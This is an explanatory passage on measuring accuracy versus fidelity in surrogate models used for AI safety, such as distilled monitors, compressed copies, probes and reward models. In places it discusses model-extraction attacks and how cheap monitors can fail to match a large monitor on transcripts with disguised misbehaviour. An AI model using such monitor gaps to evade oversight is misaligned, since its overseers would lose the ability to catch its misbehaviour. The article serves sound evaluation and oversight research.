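# Fidelity to the model versus accuracy on the task in surrogate-based safety tools

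## What are surrogates, and what can they be scored against?

A surrogate is an object that people use in place of another system, called its target, to explain, monitor, train or replace that target. Work on AI safety relies heavily on surrogates, mostly because the targets are hard to work with directly. A frontier language model costs too much to run as a monitor over every conversation. A network with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) contains no readable list of the reasons for its outputs, and a commercial model may sit behind an interface that hides its internals. Human judges cannot grade the millions of responses that a training run produces. So researchers build or borrow something smaller or easier to inspect and use that instead.

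Researchers can score a surrogate on accuracy, which is whether its answers are correct, and on fidelity, which is whether its answers match those of its target. Researchers who report only one of these scores can easily assume the other.

How2Judge, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Maryland, checks how-to instructions for critical failures, meaning flaws bad enough to stop a reader from reaching the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5 did this well but cost about $15 per 7,000 examples. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained How2Judge, a much smaller and cheaper open model, to reproduce 73,000 of GPT-5's annotations. On 200 examples with human labels, How2Judge matched the human majority 80.5% of the time, close to GPT-5's 83.0%.

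But How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 on only 90.5% of the same examples, so the two gave opposite verdicts on 19 of the 200. Each verdict is a yes or a no, so exactly one of them was right each time. Since their accuracies differ by 2.5 points, or 5 examples, How2Judge was wrong and GPT-5 right on 12 of the 19, and the reverse was true on the other 7. The two accuracies alone would be consistent with anything from 5 to 73 opposite verdicts. If two monitors differed at this rate over transcripts of AI agents at work, roughly one transcript in ten would be flagged by one monitor and passed by the other.

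Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 benchmark comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy of it. In 145 of them the copy had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right, so its gains and losses cancelled out. This is less surprising given what the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect, which Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. For many real tasks, many models perform nearly equally well while relying on different features of the data.

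### Accuracy and fidelity

A task is whatever the surrogate has to get right, together with the labels that count as right. Write S(x) for the surrogate's top answer on input x, T(x) for the target's, and y for the task's own label. Then

accuracy = the probability that S(x) = y

agreement = the probability that S(x) = T(x)

Agreement is the simplest measure of fidelity. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026) trains a small model to sort prompts into 60 kinds of task. It uses agreement as its main metric and warns that agreement measures imitation, not correctness.

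The two formulas differ in a single symbol, so whether a score measures fidelity or accuracy depends on where the test labels come from. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small safety filters on about 97,000 prompts labelled by Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta. They took the labels for their 6,361 test prompts from the public datasets that the prompts came from. If Llama Guard had labelled those too, every score in the paper would have measured agreement with Llama Guard while looking like accuracy. On the independent labels, their half-billion-parameter filter blocked 70.8% of harmful prompts and Llama Guard blocked 73.6%. These rates don't show whether both missed the same prompts.

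Accuracy is also measured against someone's judgments. The "correct" answers for How2Judge are the majority vote of three annotators, and a single annotator matched the others only 84.7% to 88.5% of the time.

The fidelity of one surrogate to one target can vary with the inputs and the measure, so a fidelity score means little unless both are stated. *Mid-Harness* (2026) reports on a small verifier that learned from a frontier model to choose between candidate actions for an AI agent working in a computer terminal. Comparing candidates two at a time, the verifier agreed with the frontier model on 74.6% of pairs, but it picked the same final candidate only 57.8% of the time. That second figure fell from 68.1% in the first four turns of a session to 54.1% in turns 17 to 32.

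A surrogate can also have high fidelity to its target and still miss what makes the target more accurate than a simpler model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical quantities. Some surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data.

### Activations, cross-entropy and KL divergence

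Agreement looks only at the top answer. Other scores look at the probabilities underneath it, or at numbers deeper inside the network.

A neural network processes an input in layers, and the vector of numbers it computes at each layer is called an activation. A language model computes a separate activation for each token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer.

Cross-entropy is the usual task score for language models. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.303. Cross-entropy is the average of these penalties over a text. It counts as a task score because it doesn't involve a second model. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini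 and colleagues (2019) point out a less common use, in which another model's probabilities replace the true label, so the same formula rewards imitating that model.

KL divergence compares two probability distributions and equals zero only when they are identical. For a target distribution P and a surrogate distribution Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes, of P × ln(P/Q). Suppose a large monitor gives a transcript a 0.9 chance of being harmful and 0.1 of being harmless, while its small stand-in says 0.6 and 0.4. Then

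KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

Swapping the two monitors gives 0.311, so the direction has to be stated. Work on fidelity commonly puts the target first.

Cross-entropy scores each monitor against the true label. If the transcript is harmful, the large monitor's cross-entropy is 0.105 and the small one's is 0.511. If it is harmless, the large monitor's is 2.303 and the small one's is 0.916, because the large monitor gave a higher probability of harm. The KL divergence is 0.226 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the true label.

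Two monitors can also agree despite a sizeable KL divergence, or disagree despite a tiny one. Both monitors above say "harmful", so they agree even though their probabilities differ. If a large monitor instead gives 0.51 and a small one 0.49, the KL divergence drops to 0.0008 but the verdict flips. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this relationship on 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models. The number of changed top answers grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, but the conversion factor varied fourfold between models and bodies of text. A KL figure from one paper is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions changed in another. A simpler distance, total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so 0.3 for the first pair of monitors), tracked the share of changed answers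 almost one for one.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) divides such scores into capability metrics, such as accuracy, and distance metrics, such as KL divergence and "flips" (the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right). Distance metrics require the original model for comparison. Anyone with a test set can compute capability metrics, which is probably why they appear much more often.

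### The main kinds of surrogate

A distilled student is a small model trained on a larger model's outputs. Examples include How2Judge and the filters trained on Llama Guard's. A compressed copy is closer to its target because it is made from the same network, by storing the parameters at lower precision (quantization) or deleting some of them.

Extracted rules are a decision tree or a list of if-then statements that researchers fit to a network's answers, hoping people can read the result. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists many scores for comparing a surrogate's outputs with the network's, from plain accuracy to correlation and KL divergence. Surrogates can also take other readable forms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates of clinical risk models using only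 their answers to its queries. The surrogates' predictions differed from the originals' by 0.126 in log-odds on average, about the difference between a 50% risk and a 53% risk.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether a request seeks help with a biological weapon. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes for that purpose in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored, and added almost no computation, since the model computes its activations anyway.

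A reward model learns from human or AI preferences between responses. It then scores new responses, and those scores are used to train another model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope that a person can name what each feature stands for, which is seldom possible with the activation's raw numbers. A transcoder is a similar sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. Swapping transcoders into a model produces a replacement model, whose intermediate steps are easier to trace than the original's.

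The last kind of surrogate is an open model that researchers study in place of a closed one they cannot see inside. It need not be trained to imitate the closed model. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) study how well a measurement in the open model predicts the same measurement in the closed one. The measurement might be the model's confidence in an answer, or how much that confidence changes after someone deletes a sentence from the prompt.

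| Surrogate | Target | Usual task score | Usual fidelity score | Use in oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student | A larger teacher model | Accuracy on independent labels | Agreement with the teacher, or KL divergence | Cheap monitor, judge or filter |
| Compressed copy | The same model before compression | Benchmark accuracy | Flips, or KL divergence | Running a tested model at lower cost |
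| Extracted rules | A network's input-output behaviour | Accuracy on the data's labels | Agreement with the network's predictions | Readable account for an auditor |
| Probe | What a model represents, or what it uses | Accuracy at predicting a labelled property | Effect on behaviour of an intervention along the probe's direction | Monitoring from inside the model |
| Reward model | Human judgement | Share of held-out preferences it ranks correctly | Agreement with fresh human judgements of the trained model's responses | Training signal |
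| SAE | An activation | Cross-entropy of the model when it runs on the rebuilt activation | Reconstruction error, or KL divergence between outputs | Looking for nameable features |
| Replacement model | The original model's computation | Cross-entropy | Agreement with the original, with and without interventions | Tracing how a model reached an output |
| Open model | A closed model | Benchmark accuracy | Correlation of outputs, and of responses to edited inputs | Studying a model with private weights |

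The target column changes from row to row, and the meaning of "fidelity" changes with it. A distilled student's target is another program, which anyone with access can query again. A reward model's target is human judgement, which is expensive to collect and not fully consistent. The reward model's task labels are samples of that judgement, so its accuracy on held-out preferences is also a fidelity score, though only for the kinds of response in the test set. A compressed copy of the reward model has a different target, the original reward model. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that a four-bit copy of one reward model reversed 2.68% of the original's decisions, while accuracy changed by only 0.34 points.

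The probe's row is the hardest to fill in because the probe's target depends on the question being asked. If a probe accurately predicts a property from a layer's activation, that is strong evidence that the layer carries information about the property. It is little evidence that the model uses the information in deciding what to do, since later layers may ignore it. Testing whether the model uses it requires interventions, which deliberately change the activation to see what happens to the output.

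### Three goals for a copied model

The clearest statement of what a copy can aim for comes from computer security. In a model extraction attack, someone sends queries to a deployed model and builds a copy from the replies. Jagielski and colleagues separated the goals such an attacker might have:

- Functional equivalence: the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input.
- Fidelity: the copy matches the original as often as possible on inputs from a chosen distribution, by a chosen measure of similarity.
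- Task accuracy: the copy gives the correct label as often as possible on the real task.

They illustrate these with a picture of data points from two classes and a line that divides them, the original model's decision boundary. A functionally equivalent copy has the same boundary. A high-fidelity copy's boundary may differ in the empty regions between points, as long as every data point stays on the same side as before, including any that the original misclassifies. An accurate copy's boundary separates the two classes correctly, so it must differ from the original's wherever the original misclassifies a point.

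Even functionally equivalent networks can have different weights. For a common type of neuron, multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell the two versions apart. Proving that two networks are equivalent is computationally hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known.

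Fidelity on a distribution is easier, but ordinary training does not fully achieve it. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* that in earlier experiments by Jagielski's group, a copy trained with the original's full training data and settings reached at most 93.4% fidelity. Random starting values, the order of the data and small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic were enough to make two training runs produce different models.

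Whether a copy should aim for accuracy on the task or fidelity to the original depends on its use. A thief who wants a free image classifier cares about accuracy and would be happy to have the original's mistakes corrected. An attacker who studies the copy to find inputs that fool the original needs fidelity, including to its mistakes. In safety work, a company that wants a dangerous-prompt filter that takes little compute has the same goal as the thief, and may even gain from infidelity. When Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses a small amount of compute in front of a large one, the pair sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone, which they attribute to the two making unrelated errors. An auditor who examines a surrogate to learn how the deployed system will fail needs fidelity, like the attacker, so a surrogate without those failures is no use to the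 auditor even if it scores well on the task.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the target is wrong, since copying a right answer also means answering correctly. Training a surrogate on the target's outputs tends to make it match the target's wrong answers as well as its right ones. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of models that classify sprays of particles in physics experiments, compared 30 distilled students with identical models trained without a teacher. In every pair, the distilled model repeated more of the teacher's mistakes.

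On the 200 examples used to test How2Judge, GPT-5 contradicted the human majority 34 times, and no judge could match both on those 34. How2Judge matched GPT-5 on 27 of them and the humans on 7. A perfect copy of GPT-5 would have been 83.0% accurate, and a judge that always matched the human majority would have agreed with GPT-5 on only 83.0% of the examples. How2Judge also got 12 examples wrong that GPT-5 got right. These errors lowered both its accuracy and its fidelity, and better training could in principle remove them without trading one for the other.

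## How far can accuracy and fidelity come apart?

How2Judge and GPT-5 could have disagreed on as few as 5 or as many as 73 of the 200 examples. These limits come from counting the errors each one made. Let a be the surrogate's accuracy and b the target's.

When the accuracies differ, one of the two must be right and the other wrong on at least |a − b| of the items, and each of those is a disagreement. So

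agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

The surrogate is wrong on 1 − a of the items and the target on 1 − b. Agreement is lowest when these errors never fall on the same item. Even then both are right on everything else, so

agreement ≥ a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative)

On a yes-or-no task, the model and the surrogate agree whenever both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. So when their accuracies a and b sum to less than 1, the lowest possible fidelity is 1 − a − b instead of zero.

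A surrogate that agrees with its target on 97% of items must have an accuracy within 3 points of the target's on those items. Similar accuracy guarantees much less about agreement. A three-point difference in accuracy can still matter a lot if the target beats a simpler method by only two points, which was roughly the problem with Eshbaugh's linear surrogates.

### Two classifiers at 95%

Suppose a surrogate and its target are each 95% accurate on 1,000 yes-or-no items, so each makes 50 errors. If they share k errors, they disagree on the 50 − k items that only the surrogate gets wrong and the 50 − k items that only the target gets wrong. They therefore agree on 900 + 2k items, so agreement can be anywhere from 90% to 100%.

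At 90%, k is zero and the surrogate repeats none of the target's 50 errors. An auditor who studied this surrogate to learn how the target fails would find 50 failures that the target doesn't have.

Now suppose the errors are independent, meaning that an error by one classifier is no guide to whether the other errs on the same item. Both are right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and both wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so

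expected agreement = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905

Two classifiers with the same accuracy but independent errors would agree on 90.5% of the items, so 90% agreement is not evidence that one copies the other.

How2Judge also agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of examples. But at their lower accuracies, independent errors would have produced only 70.1% agreement, so here, unlike in the earlier case, the agreement suggests that the two tend to err on the same examples.

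*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three independently trained models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of items, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%. Ranking the two weaker models by their agreement with the 95% model would therefore always favor the 75% model as the better copy, even though neither is a copy.

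### Agreement on the target's errors

One remedy is to drop the items that the target gets right and ask how often the surrogate gives the same wrong answer on the rest:

agreement on errors = the probability that S(x) = T(x), given that T(x) ≠ y

In the example where the model and the surrogate are each 95% accurate, the share of the model's errors that the surrogate also makes can range from 0% to 100%, while overall agreement ranges only from 90% to 100%. If the errors were independent, that share would be 5%, the surrogate's error rate.

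On a yes-or-no task, anyone can work it out from three published numbers, because

share of items both get wrong = (agreement + 1 − a − b) / 2

Stanton and colleagues distilled a teacher model that labels film reviews as positive or negative into a student of the same design. The teacher was 79.4% accurate, the student was 80.4% accurate, and they agreed on 86.5% of reviews. Both were therefore wrong on 13.4% of reviews. This means the student repeated 65% of the teacher's errors, compared with about 20% if their errors had been independent.

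The formula fails when there are more than two possible answers, because both models can then get an item wrong but give different answers. Measuring how often they agree then requires each model's answer to each item. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to publish these answers alongside benchmark scores.

Accurate targets also leave few errors to study. With 50 errors, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A tester who wants a more precise estimate needs a much larger test set or a deliberately hard one.

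### Correcting for chance

Another approach keeps all the items and subtracts the agreement that independent errors would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call their version error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing human raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong, and "expected" is a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b). Independent errors give a κ of 0 on average, and a κ of 1 means the two err on exactly the same items.

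| Case | Accuracy (surrogate / target) | Agreement | Expected from independent errors | Target's errors repeated | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in common | 95% / 95% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 0% | −0.05 |
| Half of errors in common | 95% / 95% | 95.0% | 90.5% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Every target error repeated | 75% / 95% | 80.0% | 72.5% | 100% | 0.27 |
| Film-review student and teacher | 80.4% / 79.4% | 86.5% | 67.8% | 65% | 0.58 |
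| How2Judge and GPT-5 | 80.5% / 83.0% | 90.5% | 70.1% | 79% | 0.68 |

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ as the probability that a surrogate copies the target's answer, assuming it otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy. In the table's second row, a surrogate that copied 47% of the time would repeat half of the target's errors, because it would also make a few of the same errors by chance.

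This reading does not hold when the accuracies differ. The surrogate in the third row repeats all of the target's errors but scores only 0.27, the highest κ possible at those accuracies. If exactly one of the two is perfectly accurate, κ is 0, and if both are, κ is undefined.

κ is also noisy for accurate models. On 200 items, two models with 95% accuracy each make 10 errors, and one more shared error raises κ by about 0.1. Klein and colleagues recommend resampling the test items many times to get a confidence interval. When they did this for published comparisons of vision models with people, the general gap between humans and machines remained clear, but many of the differences between models did not.

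Accuracy doesn't show whether two systems make the same errors. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on altered pictures. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the networks' errors matched people's barely more than chance would predict. The networks' errors matched one another's far better, even across different designs. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows algebraically that κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is a rescaled covariance that measures whether the items that are hard for people are also hard for a model. Raw overlap, by contrast, "mostly restates accuracy".

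Error consistency still counts two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues fix this with a measure called CAPA. Its observed term is the probability that answers drawn from the two models' output distributions match, so different wrong answers lower it and each model's confidence affects it. Its expected term assumes each model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

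### Shared errors without copying

That last assumption is rarely true, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had chosen at random. Pairs of more accurate models did so more often, even after allowing for a shared developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

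Two models making the same errors more often than expected by chance doesn't prove that one copied the other. They may have learned from similar data, or some questions may have a misleading option or a wrong label.

Stanton and colleagues test whether a student network agrees with its teacher because it imitates that teacher or because it is good at the task. They train a second student with the same procedure but a different, independently trained teacher, then compare how well each student agrees with the first teacher. If the two agree with it about equally well, the first student's agreement comes from being good at the task, not from imitating that teacher in particular. In their image experiments, the second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the first student did.

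A related control, comparing the student with networks trained without the teacher, can change how a result is interpreted. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to read digits in photographs of house numbers. The teacher was 95.2% accurate, and a student trained mostly on its outputs disagreed with it on 4.2% of test images. Independent errors would have produced at least 9% disagreement. But a network trained without the teacher, on the same data in a different order, disagreed with it on only 4.5%. Another network, trained on the true labels mixed with the outputs of a fake teacher that gave every digit the same probability, also disagreed with the real teacher on 4.2%. Nearly all of the agreement above chance therefore came from the task and the shared training setup.

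The same researchers applied this control separately to the teacher's right and wrong answers, subtracting the best control's agreement with the teacher from the student's. On a harder image dataset, with a teacher trained on heavily altered images, the student's agreement on the teacher's errors was about 12 points above the control's. The gap was far smaller on the teacher's correct answers, a difference that a single figure for overall agreement would have hidden.

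*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether one language model derives from another. The test gives both models short random prompts and counts how often their next tokens match. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way. It flags the pair as related only if the suspected parent's match rate is significantly higher than that of every unrelated model used as a control. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were related, and it flagged 80–90% of the related pairs.

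Whether a control is needed depends on the claim. Agreement on errors, without subtracting the control's agreement, is enough for an auditor looking for the target's failures, because it doesn't matter to the auditor whether the surrogate copied an error or both models gave the same tempting wrong answer. A control is needed to show that distillation caused the match. It is probably also needed to judge whether the match will hold on new inputs, where the target's quirks may differ from the mistakes that most models make.

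### Targets that answer differently when asked again

So far we have assumed that the target always gives the same answer to the same input. But language models usually sample their outputs, so the same model may flag a transcript on one run and pass it on the next.

Suppose a target calls a transcript harmful on 80% of runs. Two of its runs match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so it would be unfair to expect a surrogate to match a single recorded run 100% of the time. But a surrogate that always answered "harmful" would match 80% of runs, more often than the target matches itself. The target's agreement with itself is therefore a useful reference level, but not an upper limit. A surrogate with fixed answers can match at most as often as the target gives its own most common answer.

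*Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured both levels for a simulated stock market. The target was 200 trading agents run by a DeepSeek language model. Each agent wrote an analysis of the day's news and then decided whether to buy or sell. A full 102-day run took 203,100 calls to the language model. The surrogate was a small network with 13.2 million parameters that wrote no text and always gave the same decision for the same input.

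The researchers took 1,998 first-round decisions from the test days and reran the target 20 times on each. In one version, they kept the agent's original analysis and re-sampled only the decision. In the other, the agent wrote a fresh analysis each time. The surrogate received the original analysis in the first version and wrote its own in the second.

| | Original analysis kept | New analysis each time |
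|---|---|---|
| Target's agreement with its own recorded decision | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| Surrogate's agreement with the recorded decision | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Fidelity ratio R (second row divided by first) | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| R for a surrogate that always gives the same answer | 53.4% | 63.6% |
| Estimated ceiling for a surrogate with fixed answers | 94.8% | 83.0% |
| Surrogate's agreement as a share of that ceiling | 96.0% | 87.4% |

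The first two rows show the average of the score on buys and the score on sells. Niu and colleagues call this balanced accuracy, but in the terms used here it measures fidelity, because the labels are the target's own decisions.

Agreement of 72.5% looks poor compared with 100%, but rather good compared with the target's own level of 78.6%. The ratio of 92.3% overstates how well the surrogate does, because always answering "buy" would agree with the recorded decisions 50% of the time on this balanced scale, which gives a ratio of 63.6%. The surrogate covers 94% of the distance from that 50% baseline to the target's level with the original analysis, and 79% without it. The 79% figure is more relevant for a surrogate that has to run without the target.

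These reference levels apply to one version of the target. DeepSeek doesn't let users fix the version, so the researchers repeated 128 of the cases four days later, and the levels had moved by less than 0.4 points. Over all rounds, the surrogate ran on its own outputs within each day and agreed with the recorded decisions 77.8% of the time. There is no re-sampling level to compare that with, because the researchers re-sampled only first-round decisions.

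When both models' answers vary from run to run, a comparison can use many runs of each. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs every model five times on each question and compares each of one model's runs with each of another's, which gives 25 pairs. Of the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it counts those where both runs give the same wrong answer.

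### Which inputs, and which measure?

Jagielski and colleagues point out that only a functionally equivalent copy gets a perfect fidelity score whatever inputs and measure the tester chooses. When two surrogates are both imperfect, which one scores higher can depend on those choices.

Suppose two small monitors, A and B, are candidates to replace a large one. On ordinary transcripts, A agrees with the large monitor 98% of the time and B 95%. On transcripts that contain disguised misbehaviour, A agrees 60% of the time and B 90%. If one test transcript in twenty is of the second kind, then

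A = 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

B = 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 90% = 94.8%

and A looks more faithful. If half of them are, A scores 79.0% and B 92.5%. The order flips once disguised misbehaviour makes up more than one transcript in eleven. A test set drawn from everyday traffic would favour A, even though the large monitor is presumably there for the transcripts on which A does badly.

Changing the measure can also reverse the order. In an example adapted from Goel and colleagues, the large monitor gives a transcript a 0.51 chance of being harmful, A gives it 0.49 and B gives it 0.99. Only B falls on the same side of 0.5 as the large monitor, but A is much closer to it by KL divergence (0.0008, versus 1.57 for B). B is the better stand-in here if an alarm goes off at 0.5, but if human reviewers start with the highest scores, B's score would put a borderline case first.

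There are even more ways to compare activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, lists dozens of measures and the changes that each one ignores. A popular one, linear centered kernel alignment, compares two layers by which inputs have similar activations in each. Doubling every number in a layer's activations still gives a perfect score of 1 against the original, though a later layer might compute something quite different from the doubled numbers.

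## Do distilled students copy their teachers?

Distilled students often keep most of their teacher's accuracy while giving different answers or losing its robustness or refusals. Because distillation trains a student to match its teacher's outputs, a student that scores well is easy to mistake for a copy.

### The distillation loss

A classifier computes a raw score z for every possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number τ, called the temperature, makes the probabilities more even when τ is above 1:

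p(j) = exp(z(j)/τ) / the sum of exp(z(k)/τ) over all answers k

Suppose a teacher gives a photograph a score of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 4, they are 53%, 32% and 15%.

The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, combines two penalties:

loss = α × (cross-entropy against the true label) + (1 − α) × τ² × (cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities)

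The second penalty uses temperature τ for both models, and the factor τ² stops the training signal from shrinking as τ rises. This penalty is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so α sets the balance between accuracy and fidelity. At α = 0, the student is trained without the true labels.

The teacher's probabilities, called soft labels, add information that the label "cat" lacks, such as that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether that information matters or whether any softening of the labels would work as well. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and gave students a tenth of the training images. Compared with ordinary labels, spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong classes raised accuracy by 0.4 points, while the teacher's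 soft labels raised it by 25.5 points. Using only the teacher's top answers reduced the gain.

### Students that beat their teachers

Stanton and colleagues asked whether students really copy their teachers. They set α to 0 in their main experiments, so that students learned only from the teacher.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the student copied its teacher closely. The researchers trained a small network on 200 images, which made it 84% to 86% accurate, then distilled it into a network with the same architecture using the full training set and up to 700,000 more images. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. The teacher was wrong on at least 14% of them, so the student must have repeated more than nine in ten of the teacher's errors.

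The result was very different for ResNet-56, a larger image network, on CIFAR-100. Student and teacher again had the same design, but their agreement stayed below 80% even with the largest set of distillation images. When that set was small, the student was more accurate than the teacher. As the researchers added synthetic images, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's. A perfect copy would have the same accuracy as its teacher, so a more accurate student must disagree with its teacher on some images.

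### Why the copies were poor

Lack of capacity was not the main cause of the low agreement between students and teachers. A student with the same design as its teacher can represent the teacher exactly, because it could have the same weights. When the teacher was an ensemble (several networks whose predictions are averaged), larger students agreed with it barely more than smaller ones did. Agreement was also low for another network design, for a larger image dataset and for film reviews.

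Another possibility was that students trained on too few of the teacher's answers, or the wrong ones. Stanton and colleagues distilled an ensemble of five networks, altering the training images in many ways. With flipping and cropping, at a temperature of 4, the student agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of test images. The best method, which blends pairs of images, reached only 86%, and the control students from the previous section often did nearly as well.

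The researchers also split the CIFAR-100 training images into two halves and trained the teachers on one. Students distilled on the other half copied the teachers more closely but were less accurate than students distilled on the teachers' half. Students distilled on both halves did best, though their agreement with the teachers still peaked at around 85%.

Optimization, the search for weights that reduce the loss, was a bigger obstacle. Students often disagreed with their teachers even on the images used for distillation. A student agreed with an identical teacher on 95% of its training images with 50,000 synthetic images added, but on only 60% with rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined. Yet these heavy alterations led to better agreement on new images than some milder ones did. More varied inputs give the student more information about the teacher but make the teacher harder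 to match.

Longer training helped only a little. For ResNet-20, a smaller network, agreement on the training images rose from 79.0% after 300 passes through the data to 83.3% after 5,000. The researchers then started students partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started up to a quarter of the way still disagreed with the teacher on many images, but at 37.5% of the way, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. So a near-perfect copy existed, but training from a random start didn't reach it. Starting students from the teacher's own initial weights made no difference (77.1% agreement on test images, against 77.2% from different random weights).

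### When does copying raise accuracy?

In the ResNet-56 experiment, fidelity and accuracy moved in opposite directions with a single teacher, but they rose together when Stanton and colleagues replaced that teacher with an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks. The ensemble was more accurate than any student, so students usually corrected mistakes by matching it more closely. A single network's student mostly picked up its teacher's mistakes this way, because it was already at least as accurate as the teacher.

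The students trained on different halves of the data show that, even with a better teacher, the most faithful student is not always the most accurate. But among students of ensembles, the most faithful was always the best calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities most closely matched how often it was right.

Lanzillotta and colleagues extended this work by varying how much data the student had. They trained each teacher on a full dataset, then trained pairs of students on part of it, one with the teacher's soft labels and one with the true labels. Across datasets and amounts of data, students that gained more accuracy from distillation also gained more agreement with the teacher. They therefore revised the earlier conclusion to say that most of the benefit is associated with closer agreement, although students neither reach nor need perfect agreement.

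The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-100. The last two columns use the upper limit on agreement from the previous section, assuming the teacher is 74.4% accurate, like the student trained on all the true labels.

| Share of images used | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Highest possible agreement, true labels | Highest possible agreement, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% | 38.0% | 47.8% |
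| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% | 60.9% | 86.4% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% | 91.2% | 100% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% | 100% | 97.9% |

A student that is 35.4% accurate can agree with this teacher on at most 60.9% of images. That limit rises as a weak student becomes more accurate, whatever caused the improvement, so part of the link between accuracy and agreement is arithmetic. The comparison with evenly softened labels is better evidence that the teacher's information helped.

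A teacher can help even when it is less accurate than its student. In another experiment, Lanzillotta and colleagues took networks trained on a large general image collection and adapted only their last layer to each new task. On photographs of cars, the teacher was 55.0% accurate, a student trained on true labels 70.2%, and the distilled student 73.8%. On photographs of food, where the teacher was 70.8% accurate, the distilled student was less accurate (75.1%) than the student trained on true labels (81.8%).

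The student's size matters too. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, trained language models to match the full probability distribution of the next larger model in the same family. Unlike most fidelity scores, their loss put the student's distribution first in the KL divergence, which heavily penalizes tokens that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. The model with 0.6 billion parameters gained 4.3 points on competition mathematics and 3.7 on programming. The model with 8 billion parameters lost 1.0 point on mathematics and gained 0.6 on programming. The programming test has only 164 problems, so the programming gains amount to six problems for the smaller model and one for the larger.

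### Does the teacher's uncertainty carry over?

Language-model developers often sample a single response from the teacher for each prompt and train the student to give that text a high probability. If the teacher would answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, the training data contains only one of the two answers for that prompt.

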